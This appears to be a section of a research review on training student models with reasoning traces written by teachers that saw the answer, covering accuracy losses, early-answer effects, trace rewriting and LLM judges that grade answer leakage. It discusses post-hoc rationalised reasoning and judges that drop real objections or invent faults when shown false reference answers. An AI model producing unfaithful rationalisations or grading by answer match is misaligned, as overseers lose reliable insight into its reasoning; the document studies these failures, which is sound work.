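| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that reaches the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the result from scratch and state the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
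| Neutral instruction, "final-check" | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction, "out-of-band" | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from the instruction. The two smallest losses may be slightly too low, because the researchers trained those students with a memory-saving method under which one answer-blind student scored 96.2%. Measured against that score, the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, still far below 16.2. A log showing only that the teacher could see the answer is a poor guide to how much its traces will harm a student, so the log should also record what the prompt asked for.

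The researchers next tested which of the answer-conditioned traces caused the harm. They trained one student on the 438 answer-first traces and another on the remaining 497. Because the two sets cover different problems, they also trained students on the answer-blind traces for each set's problems.

| Problems | Answer-conditioned traces | Answer-blind traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer | 64.2 | 94.0 | 29.8 |
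| 497 without one | 86.2 | 94.8 | 8.6 |

Subtracting the difference between the answer-blind students from the difference between the answer-conditioned ones removes the effect of the problems themselves:

$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 21.2.$$

This difference averaged 16.9 points over three runs. Length cannot explain it, since the answer-first traces were longer. Traces without an early answer still caused an 8.6-point drop, so filtering out answer-first traces only partly fixes the problem.

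The researchers deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each answer-first trace. The median cut was 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the trace. Training the student on the edited traces raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points, or about 83%. This percentage is approximate because the student trained on the unedited traces scored between 64.2% and 71.8%, depending on the run.

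The result complicates the researchers' account, in which the reasoning in the traces works backwards from the answer and students learn to do the same. If the whole text were reasoned backwards, cutting 1.4% of it should not help much. A simpler explanation is that the early line trains the student to give an answer before anything in the text supports one. For the pencil problem, the student would learn to write "18" right after the question. Without that line, most of the remaining reasoning seems usable. The deleted lines may also have mentioned a supplied answer, which would have taught the student to refer to a key it doesn't have. Deleting the lines removes both problems at once, so it is unclear which matters more.

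### Predicting the loss before training

If early answers cause most of the harm, a model whose answer-first rate rises sharply when it is given the answer should produce the most harmful traces. The researchers measured this rise in eight models, then trained each model on its own traces, generated with and without the answer. The table gives the rise and the accuracy loss in percentage points, and MATH-500 accuracy in percent.

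| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Untrained | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
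| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The rise in the answer-first rate and the loss of accuracy have a correlation of 0.96. A straight line through the eight data points has a slope of about 1, so each extra percentage point in the answer-first rate went with roughly one lost percentage point of accuracy. For four of the models, the researchers recorded a prediction before they tested the students, and the predictions were off by 0.2 to 5.4 percentage points.

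With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The researchers also left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students ended below 5% accuracy. It had shown the largest rise, 45.5 points, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for rises that large. The Llama model's small loss is also hard to interpret, since training on its own answer-blind traces had already lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

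Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on answer-conditioned traces improved it by 2.8 points over the untrained model, while training it on answer-blind traces for the same problems improved it by 10.1 points. A developer who saw only the 2.8-point gain could consider the training a success and miss the problem.

### Other students, teachers and tasks

Answer-conditioned traces can also harm a student that did not write them. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower when trained on Nemotron-8B's answer-conditioned traces than when trained on its answer-blind ones. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the gap was 10.2 points. The evidence is weaker for a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Qwen3-8B's traces. It scored 6.9 points lower on average, but of the three runs, one was 16.8 points lower, one was 0.2 higher and one was 4.0 lower.

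In the code experiment, where the correctness filter runs tests, the loss was 9.5 points on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. The loss appeared in all three runs, and shortening the answer-blind traces again made no difference.

The researchers also tried the recipe from *STaR*, which gives the model the answer only for problems it has failed. They added these rescued traces to Qwen3-8B's answer-blind ones, so that 45.8% of the training data was answer-conditioned. Accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 95.2% when they left the failed problems out. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rescued traces made up 27.6% of the data and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. *STaR* reported gains from this step, but its student was a much weaker model and probably benefited more from extra examples.

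### Training on chat questions

Peng and colleagues trained students on traces for 100,000 questions from LMArena. They used replies by Qwen3-Max as the reference answers and had Qwen3-235B-Instruct write the traces under the neutral, suppression and skeleton prompts. They also tested a distilled version of the skeleton method, in which they first fine-tuned the teacher on examples of skeletons and matching traces. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B.

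| Training traces | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench | IFEval | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Suppression with threat | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
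| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The first four tests cover open-ended requests, emotional understanding, precise instructions and long conversations. Skeleton traces gave better results than neutral or suppressed ones on all four, and did so for three other student models. The distilled version did better still, but its advantage is harder to interpret because its teacher had learned from reasoning written by Qwen3-Max, which did not write the other traces, and because the paper's training formulas include the reference answer in the student's input.

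The fall on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 33.3% is relative to an untrained model, so it combines the effect of answer-conditioning with that of training on chat questions, which contain little competition mathematics. The paper presents the fall as a sign that answer-conditioned traces teach harmful habits, but it is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows the value of an answer-blind control, which separates the two effects.

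Peng and colleagues did include such a control in a smaller test on ArenaHard with 16,000 questions. Students trained on ordinary answer-blind reasoning from Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for neutral answer-conditioned traces and 48.2 for skeleton traces. With Kimi2.5 as the teacher, the scores were 37.8, 35.4 and 39.6. On chat questions, answer-conditioning lowered scores by only one or two points, and the skeleton more than offset that loss. However, the answer-conditioned traces may have had an advantage, because they led to replies that a model had refined over several rounds, while the answer-blind traces presumably led to replies from a single attempt.

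### Rewriting the traces

Tang and colleagues tested whether their translator model can repair answer-conditioned traces in mathematics. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote each trace after being given the answer and told not to reveal it until the end. The four-billion-parameter translator was trained on about 35,700 of these traces, each paired with a filtered answer-blind one. Its input is only the trace, without the question or a separate copy of the answer, so it cannot solve the problem from scratch without using the trace.

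It then rewrote the suppressed traces for all 285,500 problems. The table gives the average accuracy of six students over six sets of competition mathematics. The last column shows the share of the gap between suppressed and filtered answer-blind traces that the translation closed.

| Student | Filtered answer-blind | Suppression | Skeleton | Translated | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.21 | 21.67 | 7.68 | 27.49 | 105% |
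| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.06 | 36.90 | 12.67 | 39.24 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.59 | 28.65 | 9.80 | 30.52 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.28 | 34.67 | 12.41 | 36.05 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.36 | 31.88 | 9.87 | 32.22 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.47 | 31.26 | 10.07 | 31.99 | 9% |

Every student scored higher when trained on filtered answer-blind traces than on suppressed ones, by 5.5 to 8.6 points. This supports Lee and colleagues' main finding with a much larger teacher and about 300 times as many problems. The translation helped every student, but it fully closed the gap for only one. The paper's headline result is that translated traces retain 95.0% of the accuracy from filtered traces with 35.9% of the compute, but this is an average over the two smallest students, where the method worked best.

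The translator's benefit comes from more than better wording. In a separate comparison on half the problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 17.63 after training on suppressed traces and 23.44 after training on translated ones. The score fell to 7.39 when the researchers skipped the translator model's paired training and only asked it for a more natural trace.

The choice of teacher also mattered. When Kimi-K3 wrote the suppressed traces, Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 7.44, and the existing translator raised this to 26.17 with no further training. Kimi-K3 stated the answer earlier than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and referred more often to the instruction to hide it. The low score fits Lee and colleagues' finding about early answers, although a student could also score lower because it copies remarks about an instruction it never received.

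### Why skeletons helped with chat and failed in mathematics

The two studies rank the same methods in opposite orders. Both report AIME 2025 scores for Qwen3-8B. After training on Peng and colleagues' chat questions, the student scored 35.0% with suppressed traces and 40.0% with skeleton traces. After training on Tang and colleagues' mathematics problems, it scored 43.5% with suppressed traces and 12.6% with skeleton traces. Any differences in evaluation settings are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

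Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to the type of task, since Peng and colleagues designed the skeleton for instruction-following. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A plan that names operations without their results may capture most of the useful thinking behind a chat reply, but the derivation in a competition problem consists of intermediate results, and choosing the right operation often depends on them.

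The length of the traces may matter more. Peng and colleagues' skeleton prompt asks for at most twelve steps of one or two sentences each and discourages a long chain of thought. The resulting traces averaged about 356 tokens. The neutral prompt produced traces of almost the same length, so length could not explain a difference between the methods on chat questions, but it could in mathematics. Qwen3-8B's answer-blind traces in Lee and colleagues' experiment had a median of 24,700 characters, more than ten times the length of a skeleton trace. A student trained to finish in twelve short paragraphs would have little room to search for a solution to an AIME problem. Lee and colleagues' length control doesn't rule this out, because it shortened traces by only about a quarter.

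Neither paper tests this explanation directly. Tang and colleagues do not report the length of their skeleton traces, and nobody has trained a student on answer-blind mathematics traces cut to 350 tokens. If such a student also scored around 12%, answer leakage would explain little of the skeleton's failure.

The word "suppression" also covers two different instructions. In their published prompt, Peng and colleagues ask for a finished solution first and then an explanation that must not state or hint at any of it. The explanation is therefore post hoc by design, and in mathematics it could not reach a conclusion. Tang and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step and hold back the answer until the end. This closely resembles the derive-first instruction in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which lowered the MATH-500 score by 4.3 points instead of 16.2. Suppression probably did well in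 mathematics because Tang and colleagues' prompt delayed the answer without forbidding it, so the traces could still contain a full derivation.

The traces differed in length and instruction, so these together seem a better explanation than task type alone. A fair test would use the same two prompts for both kinds of question and let the skeleton traces run as long as the problem requires.

### Early answers and word overlap

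Two findings about the text of traces also appear to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that stating the answer early caused most of the harm, while Peng and colleagues concluded that word overlap between trace and answer is a poor guide to a trace's value for training. Both can be true, because the answer-first rate depends on when a complete short answer appears, while lexical anchoring depends on the words a trace shares with a long reply, wherever they occur.

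The case against word overlap is also weaker than the paper suggests, because it rests mainly on suppression, which hardly changed the overlap score. Qwen3-8B's average over the four chat tests also hardly changed, from 61.35 to 61.43, because a fall on MultiChallenge offset gains on the other three. The skeleton prompt lowered overlap substantially and raised the average to 65.3. Across these prompts, changes in overlap tracked changes in performance about as closely as four data points could be expected to show. The stronger reason for caution is that no experiment has changed the overlap while leaving the rest of the trace unchanged.

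Lee and colleagues tested the effect of early answers by deleting the single line that contained the answer, so their evidence is causal as well as correlational. It applies to mathematics problems with short answers. When the answer is a long reply, no single line of the reasoning contains it, so an equivalent experiment would have to remove or delay many separate pieces.

### Do teachers that see the answer discourage search?

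In self-distillation with privileged information, the student learns from the token probabilities of a teacher that is given the solution, rather than by copying answer-conditioned traces. The method therefore tests whether the teacher's access to the answer can harm the student even without such traces. Robert and Qader review a proposed mechanism in which the teacher has no uncertainty to express, so it assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to avoid these words, although it still needs to reconsider and try other approaches. They cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that this training lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to a relative 17%, but helped models trained only to follow instructions.

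*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the reference by comparing a teacher that has none with teachers given one of six references for each problem, ranging from the bare answer to a complete trace. In the main set-up, the teacher used its thinking mode and the student wrote short, direct responses. After 100 updates, Qwen3-1.7B had improved by 1.8 points without any reference, 2.4 with the bare answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. Even a teacher given the answer to a different problem produced a gain of 1.7 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on seeing the answer.

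In a similar set-up, Qiu and Agarwal found that showing the teacher the solution could even reduce the benefit to students. When students answered without thinking mode, those whose teacher saw only the problem beat those whose teacher saw the solution by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. With thinking mode on, the differences were small and mixed.

Seeing the solutions helped the teachers answer correctly. On hard problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all twelve screening attempts, its success rate in new attempts rose from 1.1% to 64.2% when it could see the solution. But in a blind audit of the improved responses across three model sizes, 33.3% closely reproduced the supplied solution and only 45.7% were self-contained. A model's success with the solution in its prompt is therefore weak evidence that it can show another model how to solve the problem without it.

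Seeing the answer makes the teacher less likely to use hesitation words, but this does not by itself explain the damage to the student. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that every type of reference made the teacher less likely than the student to use words such as "wait", "but" and "check". This happened on both short, direct responses and long, thinking ones, yet training on the short responses improved the student and training on the long ones made it worse. When the researchers weakened the training signal at those words, the student's use of them hardly changed.

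Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned student wrote longer responses and more often reached the token limit without an answer. Lost hesitation alone doesn't explain this result either, because a model that had stopped reconsidering should finish sooner.

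## How language-model judges are used to grade self-containedness

Training a student takes a lot of compute and gives one score for a whole set of traces, so a developer can't use that score to decide which traces to keep. Another option is to have a language model read and grade each trace. The prompt for this LLM judge contains the text to grade, a written rubric and a format for the verdict, such as "yes" or "no", a score out of 5, or a set of labels. The judge doesn't need access to the weights of the model that wrote the trace, so it also works on traces from a commercial provider.

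The simplest judges only check whether the final answer is correct. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a problem, a model's answer and the reference answer, and had it reply "correct" or "incorrect". They used a judge because fixed matching rules can reject a right answer written in a different form.

### Three tasks for a judge

Judges that look for answer leakage perform one of three tasks. The table shows each task applied to the circular pencil solution, which uses the 18 remaining pencils to work out that the boxes held 168.

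| Task | What the judge needs | Verdict on the circular solution |
|---|---|---|
| Find a stated answer | The trace and the reference answer | It states 18 |
| Decide whether the trace stands on its own | The question and the trace | It doesn't, because nothing in the question gives the 18 |
| Decide whether a supplied answer drove the trace | The question, the trace, the reference answer and preferably an answer-blind trace for comparison | It looks driven, but the 18 could be the model's own guess |

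A judge can find a stated answer mostly by reading carefully, but to decide whether a trace is self-contained, it has to check that each step follows from the question or from earlier steps. It's safer to hide the reference answer during this check, since a judge that has seen it may overlook a gap in the reasoning.

The text of a trace alone is rarely enough to determine whether a supplied answer drove the reasoning. Without a log of the prompt or another trace to compare, a judge can only grade how answer-driven the text looks.

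A judge's instructions matter as much as the material it sees. The judge that Peng and colleagues used to rule out off-topic traces also saw the reference answer, but its instructions allowed a complete rationalisation to earn the top score.

### Yes-or-no judges for hints

Labiad and colleagues used a narrow leakage judge to screen hints. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write up to ten hints for a hard mathematics problem. A 32-billion-parameter model then made 128 attempts at the problem, divided evenly among the hints, and the smaller model earned reward when the larger one succeeded. The smaller model never received the reference answer, but it could have earned reward by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in a hint.

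To check whether hints leaked the answer, the researchers gave a language-model judge the reference answer and one hint at a time, without the problem. The judge had to reply "yes" if the hint stated the answer or an equivalent value, and "no" if it offered only methods, reformulations or partial set-ups. The researchers avoided exact string matching because short answers can match by chance. The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint.

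These rates limit how much of the improvement could come from leakage. The test set contained 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 earlier attempts. In 128 new attempts, it solved 19.0% of them at least once without hints and 39.2% with hints from the trained writer. Even if every problem with a flagged hint was solved only because of that hint, leakage would explain only 3 of the 20.2 percentage points.

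Leakage could matter more for single attempts, where the success rate rose from 0.23% to 2.18%. If the larger model always copied the answer from a flagged hint, those hints would account for about 0.44 percentage points, or a little over a fifth of the gain.

Both limits assume that the judge caught every stated answer, and neither covers a hint that leaves little of the problem to solve but doesn't state the answer. For the pencil problem, the hint "subtract 150 from 168" should receive a "no", although it leaves only one subtraction. The judge could also flag a coincidence. If the answer is 2 and a hint mentions the 2 diagonals of a square, the hint states an equivalent value, and a judge that can't see the problem has little basis for dismissing the match.

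A yes-or-no judge suits hints because a hint should never contain the answer. A complete trace normally ends with the answer, so the same judge would flag nearly every sound trace. The judge would also be of little use when the reference answer is a long reply with no single value to look for. Peng and colleagues therefore measured word overlap instead, which was 4.7% for their skeleton plans and 11.4% for the traces written from them.

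### Grading each trace with and without the answer

Peng and colleagues had a language-model judge score complete traces in two passes. In the answer-blind pass, the judge received only the question and the trace, and scored how well the trace stood on its own. In the answer-visible pass, it also received the reference answer and scored how answer-driven the trace appeared, which the researchers call post-hoc dependence. Both scores are out of 5. A good trace should score high for self-contained derivation and low for dependence.

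Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each graded 500 samples. The table gives their average scores.

| Traces | Self-contained, Claude | Self-contained, GPT | Dependence, Claude | Dependence, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 4.375 | 3.580 | 3.563 | 4.480 |
| Suppression | 4.439 | 3.690 | 3.592 | 4.380 |
| Skeleton | 4.615 | 4.113 | 3.448 | 4.155 |
| Distilled skeleton | 4.744 | 4.410 | 2.698 | 3.040 |

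Both judges rank the distilled skeleton method first and the ordinary skeleton second on both measures. Their rankings differ on whether neutral or suppressed traces depend more on the answer, and their scores for the same method can be almost a point apart.

The paper reports the variance of each set of scores, which makes it possible to check whether these differences exceed sampling error. If two sets of 500 scores have variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and are independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

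$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{500}}.$$

For the neutral traces, the variances of the dependence scores are 1.217 for Claude and 0.919 for GPT-5.4, which gives a standard error of 0.065. A difference of more than about 0.13, or two standard errors, is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Comparison of dependence scores | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
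| GPT minus Claude, neutral traces | 0.917 | 0.065 | 14.0 |
| Suppression minus neutral, Claude | 0.029 | 0.067 | 0.4 |
| Suppression minus neutral, GPT | −0.100 | 0.065 | −1.5 |
| Skeleton minus neutral, Claude | −0.115 | 0.063 | −1.8 |
| Skeleton minus neutral, GPT | −0.325 | 0.069 | −4.7 |
| Distilled skeleton minus neutral, Claude | −0.865 | 0.062 | −14.0 |
| Distilled skeleton minus neutral, GPT | −1.440 | 0.067 | −21.6 |

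The gap between the judges is far too large to be sampling error. Both judges presumably graded the same traces, so their scores are probably not independent, but even the least favourable correlation would leave a gap of about ten standard errors. GPT-5.4 gave worse scores than Claude on both measures for every method. A developer who discarded traces with a dependence score above 4 would keep the average neutral trace if Claude graded it and discard it if GPT-5.4 did. Subtracting a constant from one judge's scores would not make them match the other's, because the gap in dependence is 0.917 for neutral traces and 0.342 for distilled skeleton traces.

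The reversal between neutral and suppressed traces, by contrast, could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 scored suppressed traces higher, and a paired analysis would show that difference to be significant if each judge's scores for two traces of the same question correlate above about 0.4, but the paper doesn't report one. Either way, the judges' scores don't clearly support the paper's claim that telling a model to hide the answer makes its reasoning depend more on that answer.

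The evidence for the distilled skeleton method is much stronger, though it doesn't show that the method's traces are free of leakage. The models could see the reference answer when they wrote all four kinds of trace, and the judges graded no answer-blind traces, so it is unclear whether a dependence score of 2.698 is close to what an ordinary derivation would receive. Claude also gave the neutral traces 4.375 for self-containedness and 3.563 for dependence, so it often judged a trace to be self-contained even though it looked answer-driven.

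One example suggests that the answer-blind pass gives lower scores to traces that refer to an answer the reader cannot see. A user asked why teenage girls become fixated on the private lives of women footballers, then asked about "shipping" (imagining two people as a couple). The neutral trace began by identifying themes "from the Provided Response" and scored 3.0, while the suppressed trace scored 3.5 and both skeleton traces scored 5.0. The low score is reasonable because a reader without the reference answer cannot know what the "Provided Response" is. However, a phrase search would have caught the same trace with almost no compute.

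The paper doesn't include the prompts for the two passes, and the README of its code release, *SSR*, covers trace generation and the anchoring measures but not the judges. Other researchers therefore cannot tell what separates a score of 3 from a 4, or rerun the test with the same rubric.

### Labels with quotations as evidence

Tang and colleagues published their full rubric and replaced the overall impression with separate labels. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, received the question, the reference answer and the trace. The prompt told it to treat all three as untrusted data, so that it would not obey an instruction inside a trace, and to judge only explicit evidence instead of guessing at the writer's intentions. It assigned four main labels:

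- **Answer mentioned.** The trace states a complete answer equivalent to the reference. One part of a multi-part answer doesn't count, and neither does an intermediate number that happens to match. An answer copied into the opening restatement of the problem does count, even if a full proof follows.
- **Supplied answer acknowledged.** The trace refers to an answer as given, expected or known from outside. Writing "the answer is 18" after deriving it doesn't count.
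- **Answer-dependent shortcut.** The trace uses the supplied answer to avoid a search or a required step. It might substitute the answer into the assumptions, choose a method because it leads there, test only the supplied value, or assert the conclusion where steps are missing. The judge can leave this label undecided if the trace is truly ambiguous.
- **Complete independent derivation.** The trace gives a route from the question to the conclusion that doesn't use the supplied answer as a premise. The options are yes, partial, no and uncertain. A trace can earn a yes even if it mentions the supplied answer.

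The definition of a shortcut excludes several ordinary ways of doing mathematics. A short valid proof doesn't count as a shortcut, nor does guessing a value from the problem and then proving that it works. Working backwards is legitimate if it starts from something in the question. For example, if a question says that a number was doubled and then increased by 6 to give 20, a solver can subtract 6 and halve the result to get 7. A model can also compare its result with the supplied answer after completing its derivation. Without these exclusions, a judge could mistake sound reasoning for leakage because it starts from the end or contains a check.

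For the first three labels, the judge must support each positive verdict with an exact quotation from the trace. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that they appear in the trace, but it cannot tell whether the judge interpreted them correctly. The label for a complete independent derivation, which is closest to self-containedness, requires no quotation and is supported only by a note of fewer than 60 words that covers all the labels. The judge also sees the reference answer when assigning this label, unlike the judges in Peng and colleagues' answer-blind pass.

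According to the judge's labels, for both teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, fewer of the translator model's rewritten traces acknowledged a supplied answer or took a shortcut than the suppressed traces it started from, and more contained a complete independent derivation. When a threat was added to the suppression prompt, the resulting traces still often acknowledged the answer and took shortcuts.

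Tang and colleagues do not report checking the labels against human judgements or a second judge. The fall in shortcuts is also hard to interpret, because the shortcut label requires explicit evidence that a value came from the supplied answer. If the translator deletes "the expected answer is 18" but leaves a circular argument intact, it removes that evidence without fixing the reasoning. The rise in complete derivations is therefore more informative, provided the judge can detect circular arguments.

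The first stated answer also came later in the rewritten traces, by a measure from Lee and colleagues. Like the gains in student accuracy, this suggests that the translation changed more than a few phrases, but it doesn't show that any particular label is correct.

### A trace that is hard to label

Suppose the question asks which positive whole number n satisfies n² + n = 306, and a model that has the reference answer writes this:

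> The expected answer is 17, so try n = 17. Since 17 × 18 = 306, it works. Also, n² is less than 306 and (n + 1)² is more than 306, so n must be the whole number just below √306 ≈ 17.5, which is 17.

The trace states the answer and acknowledges that someone supplied it. It also contains a complete independent derivation, because the last sentence gets from the equation to 17 without using the supplied answer. The shortcut label is harder to decide. The model tested only the supplied answer, which the rubric lists as a shortcut, but the derivation is complete, so the model arguably didn't avoid any required step. The exclusion for checking a result doesn't clearly apply, because it covers a check made after the derivation, and this one comes before it.

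Small edits would remove the ambiguity without changing the mathematics. Moving the last sentence to the start would make the test of 17 an ordinary final check. If the trace began with "Try n = 17", the judge would have no evidence that the number came from a key, and the rubric allows a guess followed by a proof. The table shows how the rubric would probably apply to the original trace, the version without the acknowledgement, and the circular pencil solution.

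| Label | Original trace | Without the acknowledgement | Circular pencil solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied answer acknowledged | Yes | No | No |
| Answer-dependent shortcut | Yes or undecided | No | No or undecided |
| Complete independent derivation | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer who discarded every trace with a shortcut label might reject the original trace, which contains a valid proof, and keep the circular pencil solution. Keeping only traces labeled as containing a complete independent derivation would retain both versions of the proof and reject the circular solution. The derivation label is therefore better for choosing training data, although it doesn't show whether the model had seen the answer.

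## How reliable the judges are

When a judge labels a trace a complete independent derivation, the label is only as reliable as the judge. To measure that reliability, researchers need traces whose correct label they know independently of the judge, whether from a log of the prompts, from people who have read the traces, or from faults the researchers planted.

The best standard for testing a judge of answer leakage is the log of which traces were generated with the answer. A researcher would give the judge a mix of unlabeled answer-conditioned and answer-blind traces for the same problems and count how often it tells them apart. No published study appears to have done this, although Lee and colleagues' 935 matched pairs would be suitable. Peng and colleagues also generated traces with and without the answer to calibrate their anchoring scores, but their judges graded only the answer-visible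 ones. The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues' TRACE experiments, where a language model reading the traces was worse than a forced-answer probe at detecting reliance on a planted answer, especially in programming.

Other studies test related skills on traces with no leaked answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* and *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both use human labels as the standard, the first for errors in physics and the second for unfaithful reasoning. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted faults in sound mathematical solutions.

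### Showing the judge the correct answer

In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues asked whether a reference answer helps a judge check the reasoning or only the conclusion. Without seeing the answers, three models each wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated labels for all of them. GPT-5.5 had also written a third of the solutions. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were clean, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning.

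Eight judges had to decide whether each trace contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. They did this in three conditions: without the reference answer, with it presented as unverified, and with it presented as known to be correct. In the third condition, the prompt warned that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty traces a judge flagged and the share of clean traces it passed. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. If they had counted only the faulty traces caught, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have ranked first, because it flagged 94.5% of all traces, including nearly every clean one.

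The judges' mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. About a third of the gain from certification came from the judges wrongly flagging fewer clean traces. The rest came from traces with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces that contained an error but reached the correct answer, the share flagged fell by 0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to 0.030), so there is no evidence that the answer helped judges find these errors.

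A judge can catch a wrong-answer trace by comparing its conclusion with the reference. A program that did only this would flag 83 of the 107 faulty traces and pass all 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + 1\right) = 0.888.$$

The program outperforms the average judge, although it reads none of the reasoning. Among traces with correct answers, where the comparison is useless, certification raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 0.586 to 0.597.

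The estimate for the 24 traces is imprecise, and the lead author had to settle 16 of their labels. Most of the errors in these traces were harmless, as the first section explained. The two traces with no valid argument for their answer come closest to rationalisation. The average share of judges that flagged them fell from 0.875 to 0.562 with the certified answer, but two traces are too few to support a conclusion.

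### Showing the judge a false answer

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the traces fixed and gave seven of the judges false reference answers. For 82 traces with wrong answers, they presented the trace's own conclusion as the known correct answer. The share flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true reference and 0.389 lower than with no reference.

The judges dropped specific objections as well as vague suspicions. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first error when it had no reference answer. Judges passed 98 of these traces (55%) when given the matching false reference, but only 2 when given the true one.

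The researchers also took 50 clean traces and presented another model's wrong answer as the correct one. The flagging rate rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the judge blamed a step inside the reasoning, although every step was sound according to the human-checked labels. The judge based its verdict on the mismatch between the answers, then rationalised it by calling a sound step faulty.

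Stronger judges were just as vulnerable to false references. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer traces without a reference and 26.8% with the matching false reference. Anthropic's Fable 5 dropped from 83.3% to 19.2%.

Reference answers are sometimes wrong, although it is reasonable for a judge to rely on an answer that its prompt describes as correct. Of the 99 physics questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that they considered incorrect or physically defective. Their earlier study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found a similar effect in marking, where graders given a false reference solution marked correct work as wrong.

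Judges can also follow cues that have nothing to do with correctness. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare two paraphrases of the same summary. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program. The judges saw the labels first reversed, then correct. When they chose directly, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, even though the summaries were the same. When they had to write down evidence and score it first, they changed only 5% to 22%.

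That protocol may be less effective than it looks. When they saw no labels, judges using it called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, while judges giving direct verdicts almost never did. The judges using the protocol may therefore have had fewer preferences to reverse. The summaries were also nearly equivalent, which makes a preference easy to change. The physics experiment is stronger evidence that judges rationalise, because its judges disregarded specific errors they had already found.

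### What this means for grading dependence on the answer

When a judge sees the reference answer while grading traces that passed a correctness filter, every trace's conclusion matches the reference. Such matches led the physics judges to accept errors they had caught without the reference. This could inflate labels such as "complete independent derivation", which Tang and colleagues' judge assigned with the reference in view. The size of the effect is unknown, because only the 24 physics traces here combine a true reference, a matching conclusion and a known flaw.

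This bias could either raise or lower a score that measures how much the reasoning depends on the answer. Agreement with the reference could make the reasoning look sound, which would lower the score, or make each step look chosen to reach the answer, which would raise it. Yeadon and colleagues asked their judges to find errors, so their experiment doesn't show which of these happens.

Some judges receive even more information about the expected verdict. *Lie to Me* told its panel of judges which option the hint favored and that the model had changed its answer to match. It then asked them to decide whether the trace showed that the hint had influenced the reasoning. A judge given this information may treat a passing mention of the hint as an admission that the model relied on it.

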